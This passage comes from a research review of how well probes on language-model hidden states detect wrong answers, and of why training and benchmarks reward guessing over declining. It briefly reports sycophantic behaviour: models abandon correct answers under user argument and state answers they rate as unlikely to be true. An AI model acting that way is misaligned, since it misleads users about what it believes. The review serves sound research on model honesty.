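The researchers tested the model on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, they drew 1,000 answers from the model, had another model grade them, and added the reference answer if it hadn't come up. The output scores were the answer's probability, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True). The probe's training questions shared no people, companies or works with the test questions, so the probe couldn't have learned the tested facts during its own training.

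The table shows the scores for "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" in Gemma 2 9B. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Answer's probability | P(True) | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
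| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranks these answers perfectly, although the model usually outputs "BMW" and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. But all six scores are below 0.5, so a cut-off there would reject every answer, including "Volvo", which is correct but scores only 0.080. A probe can rank the candidate answers to one question without giving scores that can be compared across questions, which are needed to decide which answers to trust.

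Over all the questions, K was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best output score. This gap is relative, so if the output score ordered half the pairs correctly, the probe would order 70% correctly. The gap varied widely between models. It was 14% for Llama 3 8B, 48% for Mistral 7B and 57% for Gemma 2 9B. A smaller experiment on Qwen3-32B gave a gap of 12.5%.

In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it, so repeated sampling couldn't recover it.

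Using the probe to choose among sampled answers improved accuracy modestly. The models' default answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the most probable sampled answer raised this to 22.3%, and choosing the one with the highest probe score raised it to 23.7%. When the researchers added the reference answer to the candidates wherever it was missing, the probe's choices were right 32.0% of the time, but this requires already knowing the answer.

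The comparison also favors the probe because it learned from labelled examples, while the output scores had no such training. The formal definition requires the probe to beat every possible output score, but the study tried only three. P(True) beat the other two in every setting and is why Llama's gap is small, so a better way of questioning the model might narrow the gap further. Still, the probe's training didn't include the tested facts, so its information about them had to come from the model.

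*Revealing economic facts* (2025) found something similar for economic statistics, using language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. A linear model fitted to hidden states with a few dozen labelled examples often gave better estimates than the language model's text answers, especially for less common statistics. The linear model again had the advantage of labelled examples, although one version also worked without any for the statistic being estimated.

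### Steering stated confidence towards an internal estimate

Stated confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, even though hidden states may contain a usable estimate of it. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that the hidden states do contain this information, but the model doesn't use it when it states a number.

One study tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One prompt asked only for an answer, and another asked only how confident the model was that it could answer correctly. The researchers trained one probe on the hidden states at the end of the first prompt to predict what fraction of 50 attempts would be right. They trained another on the hidden states at the end of the second prompt to predict the model's stated confidence. On test questions in Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation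 in accuracy, and the second explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer. It was similarly low between Kumaran's probes for correctness and commitment.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions picked at random would also be almost at right angles, so the near-right angle means that the two estimates have little in common, not that they conflict. The angle also depends on how the directions are calculated. When Miao and Ungar defined each direction as the difference between the average hidden states for high and low values, the cosine reached +0.26 if the model only rated its confidence and fell to −0.63 if the prompt asked it to solve the problem as well.

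They call this drop "reasoning contamination", but the name may be misleading. The joint prompt asked for the confidence rating first, and the hidden states came from the end of the prompt, before the model had generated any reasoning. The instruction to solve the problem seems to have changed the relationship by itself.

The researchers used steering to bring the model's stated confidence into line with the accuracy probe's estimate. They asked the model for its confidence under 11 instructions, which encouraged numbers ranging from very low to very high. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state behind stated values below 25% from the average behind values above 75%. They averaged these differences across questions to get a steering vector. Adding the vector to the model's hidden states raised stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered stated confidence. On validation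 questions, they measured how much each steering strength changed the stated number. For each new question, they applied the strength that should make the model state the probe's estimate.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, this reduced calibration error from 14.9% to 3.7% for Llama, from 35.1% to 3.3% for Mistral, and from 36.0% to 10.7% for Qwen.

After steering, the stated number is essentially the probe's estimate. A developer could display that estimate directly, without steering, unless the number has to appear in the reply. The main results don't include an AUROC, so they don't show how well the steered numbers separate right from wrong answers. Because the probe reads only the question, right and wrong answers to the same question get the same target. The steering vector from MATH also shifted stated confidence on other datasets, but this doesn't show that the probe's accuracy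 estimates transfer to those datasets, which would also be necessary.

Correcting wrong answers looks harder than detecting them. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), steering seven models along directions that predicted their errors did not correct those errors. Simhi and colleagues did correct some errors by shifting hidden states, so the outcome may depend on the errors and the method.

### Whether a probe works on other tasks

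Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on each of seven datasets and tested it on the other six. Probes trained on general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA) worked on one another's datasets, but those trained on biology or arithmetic word problems mostly worked only in their own fields.

The directions of most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The paper calls this near-orthogonal, which is a loose use of the term, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. The probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which transferred well, had a similarity above 0.7. Similarity between directions explained only about 35% of the variation in how much performance a probe lost on a new task.

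Even a probe trained on six datasets did substantially worse on a seventh than one trained on the seventh itself. A single probe trained on all seven came close to the probes trained on each dataset separately. So one direction in the hidden states can work for many kinds of question, as long as the training data covers each kind. A company that wanted a probe for regulatory answers would probably have to label some regulatory answers as correct or incorrect first.

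Transfer can also fail so badly that the scores reverse. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of the 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were almost perfect on the simple statements, but their AUROC on the negated ones was close to 0, meaning that they almost always scored false statements above true ones.

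A probe that responded only to whether the city and country belong together would behave this way, because adding "not" makes statements with a matching pair false and those with a mismatched pair true. The reversal disappeared in the middle layers. A high score on familiar statements therefore can't show that a probe has found truth, and testing only one layer may miss the problem.

Probes also did poorly on statements harder than the ones they were trained on. Poulis and colleagues used sentences that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these sentences had an AUROC of 0.82, while one trained on a version with only two cities, which needs no real counting, had an AUROC of 0.57. In arithmetic, probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

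The directions also changed considerably when the prompt asked the model whether a statement was correct instead of only presenting it. For simple facts, the directions under the two prompts were almost at right angles in some layers. Asking the question also helped some probes transfer. Probes trained on two-operation arithmetic transferred only weakly to factual statements without the question, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with it.

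These tests all use statements given to the model. Poulis and colleagues also cite 2026 work that tested probes on different types of truth, such as empirical, logical and fictional. The probes transferred across most types but failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model goes along with a user's false belief. Training on all the types together restored good performance, much as joint training did across Azizian and colleagues' tasks.

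### What hidden states add to the output

A probe is worth using only if it predicts correctness better than signals that are easier to get, and whether it does can depend on which signal it is compared with. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) first reported a clear advantage for hidden states. For each of 50 multiple-choice questions, they subtracted the average hidden state for the wrong options from the hidden state for the right option, then averaged the differences to get a direction. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this direction ranked right options above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for token probabilities.

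The token-probability score was a weak baseline. It measured how likely each option's text was as a continuation of the question, without showing the model the options together. The five models chose the right answer to four-option science questions only 35 to 48% of the time with this method. A model shown lettered options together can compare them, and Kadavath and colleagues had found that large models give well-calibrated probabilities in that format.

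In the revised version, retitled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, the researchers conclude that hidden states mostly don't contain more information about correctness than the model's output does. The figures of 0.693 and 0.578 may still be accurate.

This doesn't refute Gekhman and colleagues, who asked questions without options and included P(True) among their comparisons. Hidden states might add more when the model has to produce an answer than when it only has to choose one. But in the original version, when the researchers used the direction to choose among free-text answers to trivia questions, accuracy fell slightly, from 36.0% to 35.3%. Choosing a correct answer whenever there was one would have given 46.7%.

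Other comparisons also find that much of a probe's information is already in the output. In *Detection Without Correction*, confidence measures from the output beat probes in all six models with more than 410 million parameters, by 0.087 in AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.157 for Pythia-6.9B. Probes had the advantage of working earlier, since in models above about a billion parameters their signal was strongest before the model had generated anything. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) found that controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the probe signal across 14 models. The remaining signal could be most useful for detecting confident errors, which output confidence doesn't reveal.

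The most direct test of what hidden states add is to combine them with the other signals and measure the improvement. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) did this for a Qwen and a Llama model. On multiple-choice questions, adding hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. On a task where the model had to give identifiers that exist in a database, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004, because the other signals were already close to perfect.

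Easily observed features of a question can predict whether the answer is correct about as well as a probe of the model's hidden states. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe with predictions based on features of the prompt, including the question's category. The probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate overall, which was within the noise, and 2.5 points less accurate on obscure questions.

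### Long answers and a larger model

Most of these experiments used short answers from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, tested probes on long answers and on a 70-billion-parameter model. A single score isn't much use for a long answer, which can contain dozens of claims, so they scored every token to flag invented names, dates and citations as the model wrote them.

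For training labels, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and mark which of these details it could support. They tried a plain linear probe and a version that also adjusted the model slightly with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The table compares the probes' AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B with that of the best of three uncertainty measures, including semantic entropy.

| Test | Best uncertainty measure | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
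| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes' advantage over uncertainty measures was largest on long answers. The medical and mathematical questions weren't in the training data, so these probes also transferred better than those in Azizian and colleagues' tests. But probes trained only on short answers remained about 0.10 behind on long ones, while those trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 on short ones.

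An AUROC of 0.90 still leaves many errors. When the researchers set the cut-off so that the LoRA probe flagged 10% of genuine details, it caught 72% of the invented ones in LongFact. At these rates, in a legal memo with 100 names, dates and citations, 20 of them invented, the probe would catch about 14, miss about 6 and flag 8 of the genuine ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this insufficient for high-stakes use. They also tried stopping the model whenever a score crossed a threshold, but reducing errors meaningfully this way also lost about half the correct answers.

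The figures also depend on Claude's labels, which are imperfect. In a sample of 50, a human checker agreed with Claude on 84%. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, Claude caught 81% of them but also marked 16% of unchanged details as unsupported.

The probes were designed to detect invented details, but many errors connect real details incorrectly. For example, the claim that Article 34(2) of the GDPR sets a 48-hour deadline for notifying the regulator is false, even though the article exists. The labels sometimes covered whole phrases, which may help the probes detect such errors.

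The same experiments suggest a way to check a model's answers without access to its weights. A probe attached to one model also worked on text written by another, usually with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. Someone could pass a commercial model's answer through an open model and use the open model's probe, though this would take extra computation. Obeso and colleagues tested this transfer between models only among five open models. All the probes did worse on text from the larger models, possibly because a smaller model hasn't learned the facts needed to detect their errors.

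## What internal signals track: truth, familiarity or difficulty

A probe that reads one model's hidden states can flag invented details in another model's text, so it may not depend on information available only to the model that wrote the text. Probes learn from answers marked right or wrong, but they will pick up any pattern in the hidden states that correlates with those marks.

A truth signal would be higher for a true answer than for a false answer to the same question. A familiarity signal would be high whenever the model recalls something it learned about the subject, even if it is the wrong fact. A difficulty signal would be high on questions that most models get right, whatever this model answered. Familiarity and difficulty signals also correlate with correctness, because models do better on familiar subjects and easy questions.

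The accounts disagree about wrong answers on well-known subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama. A model has processed many texts that mention Obama together with Chicago. That association can lead it to correctly complete a sentence about where he studied, but it can also lead it to produce the false sentence "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago".

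| Model's answer | Truth signal | Familiarity signal | Difficulty signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obama was born in Honolulu (right) | High | High | High |
| Obama was born in Chicago (wrong) | Low | High | High |
| Brenda Johnston, an obscure person, was born in Portland (wrong) | Low | Low | Low |

A test that uses only answers like those in the top and bottom rows can't distinguish the three signals. Even a truth signal would have limits, because nothing inside a model compares its answer with the world. At best, the hidden states could show whether an answer fits what else the model has learned. That might work in the Obama example, because the model has probably learned about Honolulu too.

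### Errors that come from recall

Cheang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 sentences about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. Llama got 3,506 of them right. They then sorted Llama's errors by how much each depended on the person's name.

They did this by interfering with attention, the step in which a token's hidden state takes in information from other tokens. They blocked attention from the tokens of the name and compared the model's output probabilities before (P) and after (Q), using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

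$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_z P(z) \ln \frac{P(z)}{M(z)} + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_z Q(z) \ln \frac{Q(z)}{M(z)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

The divergence is 0 if blocking the name changes nothing and about 0.69 (ln 2) if the two distributions have no token in common. The researchers called an error associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers. They called the other errors unassociated, since the model would have given much the same output without the name. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

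The mix of right answers, associated errors and unassociated errors depended on how well known the person was, which the researchers measured by Wikipedia page views. In the least popular group, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. In the most popular group, 52% were right, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors. A filter that removed every unassociated error in the most popular group would still leave 66 of every 100 answers, and 14 of those 66 would be wrong.

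The table shows how well several signals separated each kind of error from correct answers in Llama. The researchers trained separate probes for the two kinds of error.

| Signal | AUROC, associated errors | AUROC, unassociated errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |
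| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The last-token probe showed the same contrast on Mistral, with scores of 0.63 and 0.92. Popularity, which has nothing to do with the answer, did about as well as token probability.

Token probability does no better than chance on Llama's associated errors, but a single overall score would hide this. Because only 16% of Llama's errors were associated, the AUROC for all its errors together would be about 0.80 (0.16 × 0.49 + 0.84 × 0.86).

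Cheang and colleagues also tried to train Llama to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong. They trained it to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced one kind of error, and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions that had produced unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had produced associated ones. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so it was no more likely to decline a question when its answer would be an associated error than when it would be correct. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for associated errors only to 33%.

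### How much follows from the labels

The researchers acknowledge that some of the similarity between associated errors and correct answers follows from how they sorted the errors. They called an error associated when blocking attention from the name strongly changed the output, so it is unsurprising that attention from the name mattered for these errors.

Corrupting the hidden states at the name and at the last token also strongly affected both correct answers and associated errors. The paper cites these experiments as independent support, but they are less independent than they look. Information about the name reaches the last token through attention, so if blocking that route changes the output, corrupting the information at either end should change it too.

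The sorting also affects the detection scores. Cheang and colleagues show that when the name has a strong influence, the model's probability tends to concentrate on a few answers. Selecting errors where the name has a strong influence therefore favors errors with high token probabilities, which are hard to detect using token probability.

The probes' results are the paper's strongest evidence for the familiarity account. The researchers trained the probes specifically to separate associated errors from correct answers, and the sorting would not have erased a truth signal from the hidden states, yet the best probe reached only 0.69. That is still clearly above chance (95% interval 0.66 to 0.72), so the hidden states contain some information that separates these errors from correct answers. This information could be about truth, or about something simpler, such as birth dates being harder to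 recall than spouses. The best probe also used only the last layer at one token, and other positions might contain more.

The first version of the paper was called *Large Language Models Do Not Really Know What They Don't Know*. The current subtitle is the weaker claim that internal states "mainly" reflect recall, which fits the results better.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found a similar weakness without sorting errors by their internal causes. It tested how well detectors caught Llama 3.1 8B's errors on questions about scientists when the model could give the relevant facts if asked for them separately. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.52, and the best of three probes had 0.73. A program that checked the answers against full profiles of the scientists reached 0.93. This shows how much outside evidence can add, though the comparison isn't fair to the other detectors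 because the program had the facts available. These errors resemble the high-certainty errors that Simhi and colleagues found on questions a model could otherwise answer.

Internal signals might still carry information about correctness, but in different places depending on how familiar the subject is. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), the signal depended on information flowing from the question to the answer when the subject was well known, and came from patterns in the generated answer itself when the subject was obscure. A probe trained mainly on one kind of subject might therefore do badly on the other.

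### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

Familiarity can also determine whether a model answers at all. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declines unfamiliar questions by default. When the question is about something the model knows, a group of features (patterns in its internal activity) suppresses this default, according to a passage quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*. The model can answer wrongly when it recognises a name but doesn't know the specific fact the question asks for.

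IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes a test in which researchers asked Claude about a made-up person called Michael Batkin. Claude at first declined to answer, but when the researchers artificially added signals of familiarity, it invented plausible details. Claude had no facts about Batkin to recall, so the signal that led it to answer can't have been tracking whether those details were true.

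Recognizing a name without knowing any facts about it is a different failure from giving an associated fact as the answer. In the Obama and Chicago example, the model recalls a real connection but uses it to answer a different question, while in the Batkin example it has nothing to recall. A familiarity signal would be high in both cases. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* is based on close studies of simple tasks, so it can't show how many of Claude's ordinary errors arise this way.

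### What a model's own states add

Difficulty would explain why the probes that Ashuach and colleagues trained on another model's hidden states usually did about as well as those trained on the answering model's own. On questions that only one of two models got right, a model's own states did have an advantage of about 5% for facts, though none for mathematics. The 5% is smaller than it sounds, because it is a share of the distance to a perfect score:

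$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{own}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{other}}}{1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{other}}}$$

For Gemma 2 9B on TriviaQA, the gain averaged over layers was 0.034 in AUROC, or 6.8% of the distance to a perfect score. These figures imply an AUROC of about 0.50 for the best probe on another model and 0.53 for the probe on Gemma itself. Gemma's own probe scored about 0.75 on the full set of questions, so most of its success came from questions that both models got right or both got wrong.

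The average over layers understates the advantage at the best layer. The advantage was near zero in early layers and grew with depth, and Gemma's gain at the best layer was 0.081. This fits the idea that the extra information comes from the model's own memory of facts. In mathematics, difficulty depends mostly on the problem itself, which is the same for every model.

Another experiment suggests that much of the signal comes from the subject matter. The researchers replaced each question with a sentence that listed only its names and nouns, in the form "This text discusses...", and trained probes on the resulting hidden states. On the three factual datasets, these probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' above-chance performance. This result could reflect either familiarity or difficulty, since questions about obscure people are harder for most models. On GSM1K, a set of grade-school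 arithmetic problems, the new probes did no better than chance, as expected if the difficulty lies in the calculation.

Even a larger advantage for a model's own states wouldn't mean that the model examines itself. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that introspection requires both privileged access, meaning information in the hidden states that the input alone doesn't reveal, and a separate process that monitors the model's other computations. The second requirement is needed because every ordinary answer already depends on hidden states. They re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels computed from their own hidden states, and found that classifiers given only the input text did equally well.

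### Confidence that controls whether a model answers

A model may contain a signal but not use it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use their confidence when they decide to abstain. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 four-option factual questions and got 63.7% right. The researchers then added a fifth option, to abstain, which GPT-4o chose 56.6% of the time. Its accuracy on the questions it still answered was only slightly higher, at 69.1%.

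Calibrated token probabilities from the first round predicted which questions GPT-4o would decline. Their effect was about ten times as large as that of either question difficulty or how closely Wikipedia text matched the question. The researchers measured difficulty by how often GPT-4o was right over 20 runs with the options in different orders. Three other models also abstained more when their confidence was lower.

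To test for cause and effect, the researchers changed the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B. They took 25 questions that the model had answered correctly with high confidence and 25 that it had answered correctly with low confidence, then subtracted the average hidden state of the low-confidence group from that of the high-confidence group. Because every answer was correct, the difference could not simply reflect correctness. Adding it to the hidden states on new questions made the model abstain less, and subtracting it made the model abstain more. The abstention rate ranged from 66.5% with the largest subtraction to 7.0% with the largest addition.

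Accuracy on the answered questions fell only slightly between those extremes, from 59.2% when Gemma was most cautious to 53.7%. Per 100 questions, the model went from about 20 right answers out of 33.5 to about 50 out of 93, so about half of the extra answers were right. Confidence had a large effect on whether Gemma answered but was a poor guide to which questions it would get right.

The researchers also trained probes on Gemma's hidden state at the last token before the answer. A probe explained 58% of the variation in calibrated token probability and 39% of the variation in stated confidence. When predicting correctness, probes reached an AUROC of at most 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for calibrated token probability. Once the researchers accounted for the two confidence measures, the correctness probe could not predict abstention (0.51). They found no sign that the model used better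 information about its correctness to decide when to abstain.

The 0.59 figure comes from one model on multiple-choice questions, before the model answered. Kumaran's later probe on Gemma 4, which read the hidden state just after the answer, reached 0.66.

With both confidence measures taken into account, the hidden state still predicted whether the model abstained, with an AUROC of 0.77. The researchers don't know what other information about abstention it holds. Recognition of the subject can't be the whole explanation, because the corresponding AUROC at the end of the question, before the options, was only 0.62.

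### When the user replies

A conversation allows a different test, since a user can change the model's answer without changing the question. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers to 200 trivia questions, then applied it, without retraining, to the answers the model gave after the user's second message.

When the user only asked again, none of the wrong answers became right, but the probe's score on answers that stayed wrong rose by an average of 0.38. The score also rose when the user supplied the right answer and the model adopted it. A pure truth signal would not rise on an unchanged wrong answer, and a pure difficulty signal would not change in either case. Tran concludes that the score tracks whether the model keeps giving an answer.

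The 0.38 overstates the effect because the probe had already fitted these questions almost perfectly. The wrong answers began with scores near 0, so nearly any change would raise them. On questions the probe hadn't trained on, the rise was still 0.32 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.20 for Llama 3 8B, but the pattern did not appear in the other four models. Persistence is therefore a plausible explanation for some probes, but it has not been shown to apply to probes in general.

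When the user argued for a wrong answer, the AUROC of Qwen's probe on new questions fell from 0.848 to 0.649. The AUROC of P(True), the model's own rating of its answer, held steady at 0.852 before the argument and 0.862 after it. When the model gave up a right answer for a wrong one, P(True) itself fell by an average of 0.85, so the model was giving an answer it rated as unlikely to be true. Familiarity with the subject can't explain that fall, since the subject hadn't changed.

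### What would separate the accounts

A question's difficulty explains why probes work across models, especially in mathematics, but it can't explain a signal that ranks different answers to the same question. For example, Gekhman and colleagues' probe ranked "Volvo" above "BMW" as an answer to a question about the Volvo B58.

Familiarity explains the poor detection of associated errors and the invented details about Batkin. But if the probe had measured only how strongly the model associated an answer with the question, it should have ranked "BMW" first, because the model gave that answer a probability of 0.76. The probe's ranking would make sense if it also had some information about truth, or at least about how well an answer fits other facts the model has learned. A truth signal alone would not explain why probes do so badly on associated errors, or why they often fail on new tasks. Probes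 most likely measure a mixture of familiarity and truth, in proportions that depend on the questions. If a test includes many obscure people, a familiarity signal will look like a truth signal.

A better experiment would use questions about well-known subjects that the same model sometimes answers correctly and sometimes gets wrong. Comparing answers to the same question would rule out difficulty and familiarity with the subject as explanations. Researchers would also need to match right and wrong answers on token probability and on how much the output changed when they blocked attention from the subject, so that neither group had a stronger association with the subject. They could then train a probe on some kinds of fact, such as spouses, and test it on others, such as birthplaces. An AUROC near 0.5 would suggest that earlier probes had relied on familiarity or difficulty, while a clearly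 higher one would be good evidence of a truth signal.

The model would have to write the answers itself. *PARALLAX* (2026) warns that several popular benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. A detector can then succeed by picking up differences in the text.

To separate familiarity from difficulty, researchers could train one copy of a model on facts about invented people and leave a second copy unchanged. Only the trained copy would be able to answer questions about those people. If a probe's score rose only in that copy, the probe would be responding to what the copy had learned, not to features of the question that make it hard for every model. Adding some false facts to the training would show whether the score also rose for answers that the model had learned well but that contradicted its other training.

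## Guessing, declining to answer, and what training rewards

Kumaran and colleagues shifted Gemma 3 27B's hidden states and could make it decline two-thirds of the questions or answer nearly all of them. Most users can't do this, so they get whatever balance between answering and declining the developer's training produced. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual training methods strongly favour answering. They say pre-training produces errors on facts that the training text seldom mentions, and later training leaves many of those errors in place because the standard tests give more credit for guessing than for admitting ignorance. The researchers, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, published a revised version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

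### Why rare facts go wrong

Suppose the training text contains many true sentences of the form "X was born on" followed by a date, but never mentions Adam Kalai's birthday. The model learns that a date comes next and that all dates are about equally common. When someone asks for Kalai's birthday, it gives each date a probability near 1/365. Those probabilities are well calibrated, but any date it gives will be wrong about 364 times out of 365. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, despite being instructed to answer only if it knew.

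To turn this into a theorem, Kalai and colleagues compare writing text with an easier task, which is to sort statements into valid ones and errors. Half of the statements to be sorted come from the training text, which the theorem assumes to be free of errors, and half are random plausible errors. Any language model can do the sorting if a statement counts as valid whenever the model's probability for it exceeds a cut-off of 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If |V| is the number of valid statements, then

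$$\text{error rate} \geq 2 \times \text{(sorting error rate)} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The last term, δ, is a weak measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's own text above the cut-off and the share of the training text above it.

Two kinds of sorting mistake lead to errors in what the model writes. If the sorter accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a high probability and will often generate it. If the sorter rejects true statements, some of the training text lies below the cut-off, and a calibrated model must put about the same share of its probability there. Each true statement below the cut-off can have only a small part of that probability, and with 364 wrong dates for every right one, most of the rest goes to false statements.

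For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate depends on how many facts appear in the training text exactly once. If 20% of them do, a pretrained model should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The facts seen once are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong. They indicate how many facts the text left out, by a statistical argument that goes back to Alan Turing: if a fifth of the items seen so far have turned up only once, about a fifth of the next items will be new. The full bound for N training examples, which holds with 99% probability, is

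$$\text{error rate} \geq \text{(share seen once)} - \frac{2}{\min |E|} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where min |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, 364 for birthdays. With a hundred million examples and δ near 0, the guaranteed error rate is 18%. With one million it is only 8%, so the round figure of 20% assumes a very large training set.

The bound explains why models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, since those appear many times in the training text. But books and articles are also mentioned many times, so the bound doesn't explain why models have often made up references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

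### Tests that count "I don't know" as a wrong answer

Post-training could teach a model to decline such questions. But most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If the model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing scores higher on average even when p is only 1%.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, HLE and the programming test SWE-bench, and nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a model grade replies on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, lower than a "fair" reply containing hallucinations, which could score 5 or 6. HLE's calibration error doesn't measure hallucination, since a model that answered every question wrongly while stating 0% confidence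 would score a perfect 0.

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly, so it doesn't distinguish wrong answers from declined ones. On SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy despite making nearly four times as many errors. When the prompt said that only correct answers earned credit and told the models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower score in the ordinary test came from declining questions, not from knowing less.

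Developers' own documents have begun to treat declining to answer as better than answering wrongly. OpenAI's Model Spec, in the December 2025 version that Kalai and colleagues cite, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't assign them points. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's test results, uses a net score that adds one point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer.

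### A penalty that sets the threshold

A penalty for wrong answers can make it pay to abstain below any chosen level of confidence, t. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). With confidence p, answering is worth more than abstaining when

$$p - (1 - p)\,\frac{t}{1 - t} > 0$$

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The penalty is 1 at t = 0.5, as in the net score, 3 at t = 0.75, and 9 at t = 0.9. The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives 2 for t = 0.75.

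A model might be 60% confident that the GDPR deadline for reporting a data breach is 72 hours. On an ordinary test, answering would score 0.6 points on average. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, and the model should decline.

Penalties of this kind are old, and some national exams use them. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to state the penalty in the prompt, so that a model can guess freely in one setting and hold back in another. They call this approach an open rubric.

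They tried it on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using SimpleQA. Stating a penalty of 1 raised the models' net scores by 3 to 20 points compared with a prompt that didn't mention scoring. The researchers also tested a filter in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. In the ordinary test, the filter lowered every model's accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini and from 49% to 36% for Grok. With the penalty stated, it raised every model's net score by 3 to 12 points.

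The filter also raised the net scores when the prompt did not include the penalty. So the penalty itself rewards caution, and stating it in the prompt mainly lets one model do well under several penalties. Under the open rubric, the filter appeared to raise scores even without a penalty, but there the researchers had changed the method so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

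### Objections

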